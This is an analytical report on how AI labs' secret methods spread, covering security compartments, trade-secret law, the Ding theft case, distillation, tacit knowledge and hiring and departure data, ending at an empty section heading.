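Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the constraints from these measures to become noticeable at level 3 and to change how the whole organisation works at levels 4 and 5, but they don't estimate how much the measures would slow research. The ban on working in two top compartments would be especially hard on AI researchers, who often need to combine ideas from several areas. The experts mostly agreed that strict security is expensive, but disagreed about whether it's worth the money and lost productivity.

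Aschenbrenner argued that a 10% slowdown might hurt a single lab commercially, but that the United States would be better off making 90% of the progress and keeping its secrets than making all of it and having China able to steal it immediately.

The formula for a lab's standing advantage shows when the trade would also benefit a single lab. In the earlier example, the lab found six methods a year, each of which made it 1.2 times as efficient and stayed unique for six months, for a total advantage of 1.7 times. Strict compartments that slow research by 10% would reduce its discoveries to 5.4 a year. If the compartments also keep each method unique for eight months, the lab has 3.6 unshared methods at a time and its advantage rises to 1.9 times. But if rivals would rediscover each method after six months anyway, the lab has only 2.7 unshared methods at a time and its advantage falls to 1.6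 times. Strict secrecy therefore helps a lab only if its methods would otherwise leak well before rivals rediscovered them.

### Researchers who change employer

Trade-secret law limits what researchers can take to a new job. US law defines a trade secret as information that is valuable partly because competitors don't know it, and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets a company sue someone who wrongfully takes, discloses or uses such information. The company has no claim against a rival who discovers the same method independently or works it out by studying a lawfully obtained product.

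A departing researcher may use general skills, experience and anything already public. They may not take code or documents, or apply a former employer's secret methods, even from memory. This boundary is hard to enforce, particularly when the knowledge is about what failed. In the earlier example, ruling out eight of ten approaches cut a rival's average search from 16.5 months to 4.5. A new employee could provide much of that benefit by discouraging work on those eight approaches in meetings, which to an outsider would look like the team's good judgement.

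Most of the leading American labs have their headquarters in California, where the law makes it easy for researchers to move between them. The state voids non-compete clauses, which stop people from joining a competitor after they leave, with narrow exceptions such as for someone selling a business. California courts also refuse to block a move merely because the new job would make it hard to avoid using the former employer's secrets. A researcher can therefore leave OpenAI on a Friday and start at Anthropic on Monday, though they still owe OpenAI a duty of confidentiality.

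British employers have more power to delay a move. Courts in England will enforce a non-compete clause if it protects a legitimate business interest and goes no further than reasonably necessary. An employer can also require several months' notice and, if the contract allows it, put the employee on "garden leave", paying them to stay at home until the notice runs out. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind, based in London, had non-competes of up to a year for some British staff.

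The delay can remove much of what a new employer hopes to gain. In the earlier example, if every method stays unique for six months, a researcher who moves immediately brings three secret methods. After a six-month wait, the researcher brings none, because rivals have found all three by then. They would still bring their skills and any unusually long-lived secrets.

Job moves help leading labs as well as those behind. Epoch AI points out that some researchers leave labs with a lot of compute for labs with less, as when they go from OpenAI to France's Mistral AI, but others move in the opposite direction. One paper it cites found that, in other industries, a firm's market value rises by 2–3% when firms working on similar technology increase their research spending by 10%. This isn't directly comparable to a lead in AI, but Epoch AI doubts that an effect of that size could make up for a tenfold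 gap in compute.

xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI shows how hard it is to prove that employees who changed labs passed on secrets. Elon Musk's xAI sued in September 2025, alleging that former employees had taken confidential information, including source code for its Grok chatbot, to new jobs at OpenAI. Judge Rita Lin dismissed one version of the suit in February 2026 and a later version on 15 June. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026), she found that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer, Xuechen Li, to misuse xAI's secrets, or that Li revealed any in a presentation he gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) adds that xAI hadn't shown that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have disclosed secrets.

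Lin dismissed the case with prejudice, which means xAI can't file the same claims again, and said it would be "futile" for the company to continue. The lawsuit isn't evidence that Grok's methods reached OpenAI, but former xAI staff could still have brought useful knowledge with them, since much of what they knew may have been theirs to use.

### Theft

The best-documented case of AI secrets being stolen is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. Prosecutors said he began stealing files three years later, while a Chinese technology startup was trying to hire him, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The Wire China reports that he copied more than 14,000 pages to a personal account and founded his own company in China while still working for Google. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of seven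 counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft.

In August, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned Ding's economic espionage convictions. The offense requires an intention to benefit a foreign government, or at least knowledge that the theft will do so, and Chhabria ruled that prosecutors had proved neither. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes his finding that nothing at trial indicated that any of Ding's colleagues in China had ties to the government. The evidence suggested only that Ding eventually wanted to profit from the theft. Chhabria upheld the theft convictions but called the thefts "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports.

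On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities linked to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

The case is weaker evidence about how AI methods spread than the headlines suggest. Ding mainly took information about Google's chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. RAND's definition of an algorithmic insight excludes the chips, though it may cover some of the software. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he passed the files to anyone. The Wire China also reports doubts about how useful his knowledge was. One Chinese company warned a recruiter that Google's systems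 were so specific to Google that its engineers might struggle elsewhere. A venture capital firm rejected Ding's first start-up partly because the pitch left too many technical points unexplained.

Ding once told a business partner that Google's documents were confidential but that knowledge was not, after someone had left the job. He was wrong about the law, because a trade secret is still a secret when someone carries it only in memory. But he was fairly accurate about what companies can detect, since Google's logs recorded the files he copied and couldn't record what he remembered.

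Google was slow to notice even the copying. Ding began in May 2022, and Google's investigators first questioned him in December 2023. They had found only 66 uploaded files, so they had him sign a statement that he had deleted any confidential material and closed the case. They discovered the other files after someone told them about a presentation in Beijing, where Ding claimed in his slides to be one of fewer than ten people in the world who could build such a large computing system.

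Google might never have noticed a thief who avoided the stage. Public cases therefore overrepresent careless thieves, and they can't show how common theft is. One known theft suggests a total of about two if companies catch half of all thieves, but about 20 if they catch 5%. Nobody outside the labs has a good estimate of that rate, and the labs may not have one either.

A thief can learn a lab's methods without copying files. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list eavesdropping among their attack vectors, and a recorder hidden in a meeting room could capture research plans and methods. A lab therefore can't conclude that its methods are safe just because it finds no sign that anyone accessed its weights.

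### Distillation

A company can distill a rival's model without help from inside the lab. In 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this. MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude, which Epoch AI estimates at 100 billion tokens, assuming about 10,000 tokens per exchange, as Nathan Lambert suggested. Even at 1,000 tokens per exchange, MiniMax would have collected 10 billion tokens, more than twice what DeepSeek used to distill R1 into smaller models.

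Outsiders can't easily check such accusations. Only Anthropic has full records of how customers use Claude, and it competes with the companies it accuses. One independent test looks for words and phrases that a model uses unusually often, then groups models that share them into a family tree. The results could mean that DeepSeek switched from training on text from OpenAI's models to training on text from Google's Gemini. But Epoch AI is unsure how much weight to give this evidence, and mentions suggestions that Anthropic's models might have been trained on text from DeepSeek's. Models can also end up with the same phrases because they were trained on AI-written text from the web, without any deliberate distillation.

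Epoch AI has rather limited evidence for its estimate that distillation reduces compute several-fold across a broad range of skills. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks while training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only part of its training process, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving. OpenAI's mini models may have several times fewer parameters than the models they were distilled from, yet people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. However, the mini models are often worse at recalling facts. The Olmo 3 example shows a saving in data and the OpenAI example a saving in model size, and neither can be easily converted into a saving in compute.

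A several-fold saving in compute could still shorten a lab's lag considerably. Suppose a lab has a tenth of the leader's compute and equally good methods. If effective compute at the frontier grows fifteenfold a year, as RAND's figures imply, the lab will be about ten months behind. If distillation makes its compute four times as effective, the gap shrinks to 2.5-fold, or about four months. The average lag Epoch AI reports for open-weight models is also four months. The match may be a coincidence, but it shows that distillation could account for much of the catching up even if no secret methods leaked.

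Distillation alone probably can't produce a model that reasons well across many kinds of task. Lambert points out that this usually takes large-scale trial and error. A company that copies Claude's answers still has to build the tasks and the training system for that stage, and it needs its own methods to do so.

The law on distillation is less clear than the law on stolen files, since studying a product is often legal. Labs' terms of service typically forbid customers from using a model's outputs to build a competitor, but these terms are hard to enforce against a company in another country. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* reports that the White House has accused China of distilling models on an industrial scale and promised to share intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It adds that enforcement has been most active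 in hardware, where prosecutors have pursued people suspected of smuggling chips and servers.

### The forecast of leaks to China

In June 2024 Aschenbrenner predicted that American labs would leak "key AGI breakthroughs" to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He stated the forecast unconditionally in one passage, but in another he made it depend on labs failing to improve their security. The 24 months ended in June 2026.

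Chinese companies did obtain the most important new method of the period. DeepSeek released R1, whose training relied heavily on trial and error, only seven months after Aschenbrenner wrote. He had predicted a leak, but R1 doesn't show that there was one. DeepSeek may have worked out the method itself, perhaps with hints from o1's visible behaviour, or heard something about it from people who knew.

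Aschenbrenner was right that China would soon have the key methods, but the public cases don't prove his explanation of how it would get them. Ding took his files before Aschenbrenner made the forecast, and the court found no proof that Ding meant to help the Chinese government. The xAI lawsuit involved two American companies. Anthropic's accusations are about copying what Claude can do, which doesn't require knowing how Anthropic trained it. The forecast is also hard to score because Aschenbrenner didn't specify which breakthroughs would count.

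Aschenbrenner also quoted a much stronger claim by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who assumed that China was already receiving nightly downloads of all American AI research and code. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, whose spending is known, use a lot of compute on experiments, which would be odd if they could read the leaders' results. This is some evidence against the claim, at least for those companies, though Chinese intelligence agencies could still have the material without sharing it with them.

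The lack of a proven leak should change an analyst's mind only slightly. Suppose the analyst starts with a 50% chance that China has stolen at least one key method, and thinks a theft would have only a 10% chance of becoming public within two years. After two years without a public case, the 50% falls to 47%. A distinctive and arbitrary detail, such as an odd numerical setting, would be stronger evidence if it appeared in both a Chinese company's published code and an American lab's private code. But only someone who had seen the private code would notice the match, and the American lab might prefer not to confirm that the setting was one of its secrets.

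## Judging what cannot be learned from papers or code

A rival that obtains a lab's code and documents may still fail to match its models if some of the skill needed to build them exists only in the heads of the lab's staff. The physical chemist Michael Polanyi introduced the idea that scientists rely on such tacit knowledge, and summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell". Riding a bicycle is the usual example. As the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi point out in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, most people can ride one, but few could explain how, and nobody teaches a child to ride with a long list of instructions.

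### A laser that nobody could build from articles

In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins traced how laboratories learned to build a new kind of gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had one running in 1968 and announced it in 1970. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simplest version could build another in a few days. In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and interviewed people at each.

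Nobody he spoke to had succeeded using written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or phoned a laboratory with a working laser, or hired someone from one. Even then, their first attempts often failed, and they had to phone or visit again. One group built what looked like an exact copy of a working laser, couldn't make it work and gave up.

The builders often didn't know which details mattered. In a later *Physics Today* Q&A, Collins gave the example of the wire that joins the capacitor to the top electrode. A circuit diagram shows the wire, but not how short it has to be. People who had seen a working laser built a frame to hold the heavy capacitor close to the electrode. Those who had seen only the diagram put the capacitor on the bench, and the longer wire had too much inductance (opposition to rapid changes in current) for the laser to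 work. Other details mattered less than the builders thought. One laboratory could not machine its electrodes to the precise curves it had been given, while an American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail with complete success.

Some of the gaps were deliberate. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that the information in a published article is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Other scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. The failures therefore reflect secrecy as well as tacit knowledge, and an analyst studying an AI lab will have the same trouble separating the two.

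Collins concluded that all knowledge depends partly on tacit rules, which may be impossible to write down even in principle. But anyone can write down the length of the wire once somebody has noticed that it matters. A lead that depends on details like this could disappear suddenly.

### Copying the atomic bomb

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that the world could partly lose the ability to make nuclear weapons. If designers stopped work and trained no successors, a later generation would have to reinvent much of what their predecessors knew, even if the physics textbooks survived.

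The version of the study in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* draws on interviews with nearly fifty current and retired staff of American weapons laboratories. Designers used simulation programs of up to a million lines, but said they still needed judgement to decide which parts of a program to trust. One had tried to put this knowledge into a classified textbook and failed. A new designer needed about five years to become useful, and in the late 1980s the country had only about fifty good designers.

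Espionage provided a natural test of how much documents can convey. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet designers set out to copy it and took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it. Britain also took longer than the original project and produced a noticeably different design, although several British scientists had worked on the American bomb.

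These delays had other causes besides a lack of tacit knowledge. The Soviet Union, for example, also had to build a plutonium industry in a country devastated by war. MacKenzie acknowledges that some of the designers' testimony came from opponents of a nuclear test ban, who had a reason to stress that no computer could replace their experience. Judgement also mattered most for light, powerful weapons designed close to the point of failure, because cruder bombs left more room for error. By analogy, a company may need much less tacit knowledge to match last year's AI models than to train the best model in the world.

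### What might be tacit in training a large model

Deciding which experiments to run is probably the most valuable of these skills, since labs spend most of their compute on experiments. A researcher who has seen hundreds of results may recognise a bad idea quickly without being able to explain why. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding et al., 2026) notes that researchers at both Anthropic and OpenAI increasingly let AI agents run their experiments but still decide themselves which results to trust. This suggests that the labs find this judgement harder to delegate than the experiments, though they may also want a person to be accountable.

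Researchers also have to judge whether a gain in a small experiment will hold in a large one. Scaling laws let them calculate some of this. OpenAI reported that it had predicted GPT-4's final error from models trained with no more than a ten-thousandth of the compute. But researchers still have to judge when a scaling law no longer applies. OpenAI's 2020 scaling law for allocating compute, for example, was wrong for large models.

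Training runs can also go wrong partway through. In 2022 Meta published the logbook of OPT-175B, a language model about the size of GPT-3. Over two months, hardware failures contributed to at least 35 manual restarts. At times the model's error also shot up, and the engineers went back to an earlier saved copy and lowered the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model. They gradually learned which internal measurements showed that a saved copy was healthy enough to restart from, and they published this as a rule that others could follow.

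Large runs also need people with different skills to work together. In *What It Takes to Compete in AI with the Latent Space Podcast*, Schneider and Hauser (2024) asked two podcasters whether a spy could catch up with OpenAI by stealing GPT-4's weights and reading the company's emails for a few months. Shawn Wang thought the emails would leave out a lot of hard-won expertise in running huge clusters of chips, some of it specific to the data centre that Microsoft had built for OpenAI. Alessio Fanelli added that a researcher may leave a lab with a unique idea but lack the systems and hardware experts to make it work. Both were commenting from outside the labs. They also thought the gap between open-weight and closed models was widening, but it has since narrowed to a few months.

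### Why the craft may be easy to copy

Software is easier to copy than lasers or bombs. A configuration file can record every setting of a training run, and a computer can apply those settings without anyone understanding the reasons for them. Copies of a file are identical, whereas machined parts such as electrodes always vary slightly. Labs also keep records of failed experiments, which contain much of what an experienced researcher knows.

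The copied files still have to work on different machines. Salunkhe and colleagues found that their computing cluster rarely matched the hardware and software a paper's authors had used, so repeating a known set-up was often not enough. Adapting a training system to a new cluster of 100,000 chips is presumably harder.

New companies have nevertheless reached the frontier quickly. Moonshot AI, founded in 2023, released Kimi K3 in July 2026. K3 scored 57 on a general intelligence index, just behind Claude Fable 5 at 60 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 59, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. It beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, and Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) by the blogger scaling01.

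Distillation may explain some of Kimi K3's ability, since a company that trains its model on a stronger model's answers needs less skill of its own. But K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and engineers can't learn how to keep a training run of that size stable from another model's answers. Moonshot must have learned most of that skill, or hired people who had it, within about three years.

Open technical reports help too. Earlier in 2026 Moonshot had published one of the techniques behind K3, which lets later layers of the network draw directly on the output of earlier ones. In its experiments, a model with this change matched a standard one using 20% less training compute. Any lab could try the technique, just as other Chinese companies had built on DeepSeek's papers. But companies such as Alibaba already had experienced engineers, and a report that is enough for them may not be enough for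 a newcomer. Collins saw something similar among the laser builders, where laboratories with more relevant expertise tended to need fewer visits.

### Testing how much a paper conveys

Several researchers have measured how far a written paper is enough to reproduce a result. In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019), Edward Raff tried to reproduce 255 machine-learning papers without looking at the authors' code and succeeded with 162, or 64%. He succeeded more often with papers that were easy to read, that specified their hyperparameters (the settings researchers choose before training), or whose authors answered his emails. The last finding resembles the laser builders' phone calls, although authors who reply may also write clearer papers. Papers with released code were no easier to reproduce, but Raff didn't use the code, so his study didn't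 measure how much it would have helped.

AI agents have made larger tests practical. For *PaperBench* (2025), Starace, Jaffe and colleagues at OpenAI chose 20 prominent papers from a 2024 machine-learning conference and asked agents to write all the code from scratch. They worked with an author of each paper to break the task into checklists, with 8,316 items in total. Some items cover whether the code is right, others whether it ran and whether the results match the paper. The researchers run each agent's code on a fresh machine, and a language model marks the checklist.

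The best agent in the main test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. On three of the papers, machine learning PhD students and graduates scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work, counting the best of three attempts at each paper. OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6% on the same three.

The people ran out of time and most of the AI models often stopped early, so these scores don't show that the papers left out most of what a reader needed. The better evidence of missing knowledge is that Starace and colleagues gave everyone a list of clarifications from the original authors for every paper. Scores might have been lower without them.

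Newer scores are hard to compare. LLM Stats' *PaperBench* page lists 63.5% for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, but doesn't specify whether the model took the full test or an easier version that grades only the code. o1 scored 43.4% on the easier version and 24.4% on the full one with a similar set-up.

Salunkhe and colleagues looked more directly at what the code adds. They asked four agents to reproduce, within a set tolerance, one central result from each of 100 papers from a 2025 conference. The table gives the best agent's success rate for each group of papers.

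| What the papers' authors had released | Papers | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained weights | 34 | 41% |
| Code and data, but no weights | 33 | 27% |
| No code | 33 | 15% |

Code seems to contain much that papers leave out, though the groups consist of different papers and an agent without code has more work to do. Missing information can't explain every failure, because the agents failed on most papers even when they had everything. Failed attempts used only 29% of their computing allowance on average. The most common mistake was writing the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. None of the four agents used one of the strongest models available, so 41% is probably well below what AI could achieve in late 2026.

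The skill of filling in a paper's gaps can also be trained. Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, describe a paper as a compressed account of research that always loses some detail. They trained a fairly small model, Faraday, to recreate the figures in machine-learning papers by directing a stronger coding agent. On papers from other sciences, which it hadn't trained on, Faraday did better than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 60% of tasks. Its average advantage was a modest 6% over Claude and 8% over GPT-5.5. Still, Faraday learned the skill without anyone having to write it down, and its weights can be copied like any other file, so if AI agents do more of the research, some of a lab's craft may become easier to steal.

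All these tests use papers that researchers wrote for others to read, and most of the experiments are small, so the tests can't show how much a stolen internal document would reveal about a frontier training run.

### Signs that a lead depends on tacit skill

An analyst can look for well-funded newcomers that tried to build a frontier model and failed. Such failures are most informative when the company had plenty of chips and used public methods. But companies seldom announce failed runs, and a poor model may result from bad management. Inexperience can also lead a company to waste compute, as may have happened with Grok 3, which xAI released less than two years after its founding. A newcomer that needs four times as much compute as an established lab for the same result may lack know-how even if its model is good.

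Hiring patterns offer another clue. If one person knows the whole method a company wants, the company needs to hire only that person. If it hires a whole team, it may believe that the skill is spread among people who are used to working together. Britain was slow to build an atomic bomb even though some of its scientists had worked on the American project, which suggests that a few people may not be enough. But a company may also hire a team to save time or to weaken a rival, and the team may do worse without its old tools and computing clusters.

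The most useful measure is probably the time between learning how a method works and matching its results. Suppose a newcomer with enough chips reads about a method in January and matches the results in September. If the final training run took three months, it spent the other five on experiments, engineering and learning the necessary skills. If an experienced lab with similar resources needs only two months before a three-month run, the newcomer's lack of experience delayed it by about three months.

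The comparison works best for methods whose inventors have published the code and settings, because secrecy then explains little of the delay. The four-month gap between o1 and DeepSeek-R1 is less useful, because DeepSeek had to work out the method as well as learn to use it.

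## Reading hiring, departure and citation data

Researchers take secret methods and tacit skill with them when they change jobs, so a lab that keeps hiring from its rivals may be gaining an advantage that a count of its chips would miss. Outsiders can follow many of these moves because researchers list their jobs online and put their names on papers, and labs advertise for staff. But nobody created these records to measure a lab's lead, and they often omit the people an analyst most wants to count.

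### What the public records contain

Most counts of AI staff come from online profiles, especially on LinkedIn, where people list their employers, job titles and dates. The analyst then has to decide who works on AI. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) searched the titles and descriptions in about 460 million American job records for AI-related keywords and counted everyone with a match, a total of 1.2 million people. A search like this can miss an OpenAI researcher whose profile gives only the title "member of technical staff" and include a consultant who once mentioned machine learning.

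*Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is stricter and counts only jobs that need specialised skills and contribute directly to building AI systems. Even so, it would count an engineer who builds a bank's fraud detector the same as one who trains Claude.

Profile studies can also be years out of date. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* came out in October 2026, but its maps of moves between firms show 2022, and OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT until the end of that year.

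Author lists are better evidence of who worked on a particular model. DeepSeek puts a star beside the names of people who have left. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) lists about 270 people under research and engineering, ten of them with stars. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), which came out in September, lists about 465, nine of them with stars. Seven of those nine appeared without a star on the earlier list, so DeepSeek lost at least seven of roughly 260 researchers between the two papers, or just under 3%.

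The true loss may be larger. Several people without stars on the first list are missing from the second, and they may have left, worked on another model or changed the name they sign with. One author seems to have gone from "Y.W. Ma" to "Y.W. M." Six others moved from the research list to the business and compliance list, so an analyst who compared only the research lists would wrongly count them as departures. The growth from 270 names to 465 is just as hard to interpret, because DeepSeek may have hired about 200 people or assigned more existing staff to the new model.

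Job advertisements give some idea of what a lab wants to do next. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, examined the roles that frontier labs were advertising in March 2026. Research made up only 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI, while sales and related work made up 31% and 28%. They warn that one advert may lead to ten hires or none, and that a team with 20 open roles could be large and growing or might not exist yet. A small percentage can still be a fair number of jobs. OpenAI's 21 chip development roles were 3% of its total, which implies about 700 open roles, around 50 of them in research.

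Adverts are more useful for working out what kinds of training a lab is investing in. Anthropic wanted people to build highly realistic settings for training AI agents on long tasks, and OpenAI wanted researchers for a team that trains models through self-play and simulators. These adverts show a rival what a lab is working on but not how it does it, and a lab can leave out its most sensitive projects. xAI advertised 27 roles for work on human-made training data. Other labs depend on the same kind of work, but Denain and Hutcheson note that they tend to outsource it or recruit less visibly.

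Job adverts usually disappear when a company fills or cancels the position. Epoch AI now keeps a daily archive of adverts from Anthropic and OpenAI, so an analyst can check when a team started recruiting and whether it later stopped. The archive doesn't cover DeepMind or any Chinese lab.

### Zeki's count of arrivals and departures

The most detailed recent figures on moves between labs come from Zeki Data, a British data company. Nolan (2026) reports Zeki's analysis in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*. Zeki compiled the analysis from public information in August 2026, and it covers 20,900 people in research and advanced-engineering roles at ten companies. Zeki counted research scientists, research engineers, machine-learning engineers, applied scientists and members of technical staff. It left out managers, executives, interns, and customer-facing and non-technical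 staff.

Zeki's main measure is the arrivals-to-departures ratio, the number of people a lab hires in a period divided by the number who leave. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. In 2025 the ratio was 22 at Anthropic, 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. Of the people who left DeepMind in the 12 months before the analysis, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

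The first and last figures in DeepMind's decline need careful reading. The ratio of 12 is for the quarter that began in April 2023, the month Google merged its Brain research team with DeepMind. If Zeki counted Brain researchers who updated their employer as new arrivals, that ratio is too high. The latest figure covers two months at most, because the third quarter of 2026 wasn't over when Zeki compiled its data.

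DeepMind's share of research and engineering hires across Europe, the Middle East and Africa also fell, from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% in 2025–26. Zeki recorded no sharper fall for a major lab in any region. But DeepMind may have hired as many people there as before. Its share would still have fallen this far if all the companies' combined hiring had grown to 2.6 times its earlier level.

### How growth raises the ratio

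A fast-growing lab will have a high ratio of hires to departures even if its staff leave at an ordinary rate. Suppose two labs each start the year with 100 researchers and lose ten. One grows by 10%, so it must hire 20 people, and its ratio is 2. The other doubles in size, so it must hire 110, and its ratio is 11.

An analyst who knows how fast a lab is growing can correct for this. Let *e* be the year's exits as a fraction of the staff at the start, *g* the growth in staff over the year and *r* the arrivals-to-departures ratio. Hires are then *r* × *e*, and growth is hires minus exits, so *g* = *re* − *e*. Rearranging gives

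*e* = *g* / (*r* − 1)

Nolan also gives Zeki's annual growth rates for research and engineering staff, which the table combines with the ratios. When a lab more than doubles in a year, many of its staff arrived partway through, so the last column compares exits with the average of its staff numbers at the start and end of the year.

| Lab | Annual growth | Arrivals per departure | Exits as a share of starting staff | Exits as a share of average staff |
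|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 152% | 22 | 7% | 4% |
| OpenAI | 97% | 5.7 | 21% | 14% |
| Google DeepMind | 27% | 2 | 27% | 24% |

Anthropic's ratio is 11 times DeepMind's, but DeepMind's exit rate as a share of starting staff is less than four times Anthropic's. OpenAI also looks much closer to DeepMind by this measure than by ratio.

These exit rates are rough because the growth rates and ratios cover different periods. The growth rates appear to be averages since 2022. The ratios for Anthropic and OpenAI cover 2025, and DeepMind's covers part of one quarter. When the ratio is 2, the exit rate equals the growth rate, so if DeepMind's staff is now growing by only 10% a year, it is losing 10% a year rather than 27%, which would be lower than the table's exit rate for OpenAI.

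An earlier analysis by the venture capital firm SignalFire, reported by Fortune (2025), is a partial check. It found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, and almost 11 times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic as the reverse. After two years, 80% of Anthropic's employees were still there, compared with 78% at DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI. If people left at a steady rate, about 11% left Anthropic each year, 12% DeepMind and 18% OpenAI.

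The estimates for Anthropic and OpenAI are reasonably close to those in the table, but DeepMind's is less than half the table's figure. DeepMind's losses may have accelerated after SignalFire's study, or the 27% may be too high. SignalFire's retention figures also cover employees in general, who may stay for more or less time than researchers.

### When a lab loses share but gains people

Zeki reported that DeepMind had a net loss of specialists in language models and multimodal systems (models that also handle images or sound). Over 12 months, these specialists made up 19.2% of the people who left and 15.6% of those who joined. These percentages alone don't show whether DeepMind now has fewer of them, because that also depends on how many people left and joined in total.

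In the latest quarter, two people joined DeepMind for each one who left. At that ratio, about 19 of every 100 leavers and 31 of the 200 people who join are specialists, so DeepMind gains 12. It would lose specialists overall only if the ratio fell below 1.23 (19.2% of leavers divided by 15.6% of joiners). If the ratio was higher earlier in the year, DeepMind gained even more.

In this example, DeepMind grows by 100 people and gains 12 specialists. Specialists' share of the staff therefore falls if they made up more than 12% of it before, and rises if they made up less.

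A lab's headcount can rise while its skill falls, for example when a researcher who has led several large training runs leaves and two recent graduates arrive. Hiring and departure data also don't include moves between teams, which may change what a lab is good at. Nolan cites a Financial Times report that DeepMind reassigned most of the original AlphaFold 2 authors in a single year, some of them to projects related to Gemini.

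Zeki also found that 13 of the 29 named AlphaFold 2 authors (45%) had left DeepMind within about five years, or roughly 11% a year. The table suggests that DeepMind as a whole is now losing people faster than that.

### Following careers between the United States and China

Analysts studying Chinese AI talent often start with the names on papers and look up where each person studied and worked. This takes longer than searching job titles, but they know that everyone in the sample has done AI research.

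In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) followed 100 researchers who had earned their first degrees in China, were at American institutions in 2019, and had papers at that year's NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten worked for Chinese companies or universities, and three had gone elsewhere. The 95% confidence interval for the share who stayed is about 79% to 92%.

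A study of DeepSeek seems to point the other way. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) traced the careers of 223 researchers credited on DeepSeek's first five papers. Their June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, covers 356 researchers credited on seven papers. Just over half of those with known careers have never worked or studied outside China. Of the researchers who had moved between countries, 70% ended up in China.

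The results are compatible because Sheehan and Zhuang started with people in the United States, while Zegart and Johnston started with people who had worked on DeepSeek's models. Suppose 1,000 Chinese researchers work in the United States, 100 of them return to China, and 20 of those join the same lab. A study of that lab will find 20 people with American experience, all of whom returned, even though 90% of the original group stayed. The DeepSeek study is therefore good evidence of where DeepSeek found its people, but it doesn't reliably indicate how many researchers the United States loses.

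Zegart and Johnston also lack career records for 85 of the 356 authors. Of the remaining 271, 145 (53.5%) had purely Chinese careers. The share among all 356 would be 65% if the 85 all had purely Chinese careers too, and 41% if none did.

These percentages don't reflect how much each person matters. One of the ten researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample who returned to China is Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot AI, which developed Kimi K3.1 Pro.

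A large count of returning scientists can also be misleading without a total to compare it with. Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* describes a Stanford study of all scientific fields that found the number returning to China rose from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022. That is a 45-fold increase, but if the number of Chinese scientists abroad also grew, the chance that any one of them returned rose by less. The study identified returns from changes in scientists' affiliations, so it would probably miss someone who went home to join a company that doesn't publish.

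Some evidence suggests that fewer Chinese researchers now go to America in the first place. Between NeurIPS 2019 and NeurIPS 2022, Chinese institutions' share of the sampled authors rose from 11% to 28%, while the American share fell from 59% to 42%. But The Economist cautions that the conference may not represent the whole field. Chinese academics often need conference papers for promotion, while America's leading researchers increasingly work at secretive labs. Some of the apparent American decline may therefore be due to researchers who joined frontier labs and stopped publishing.

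### What citation counts measure

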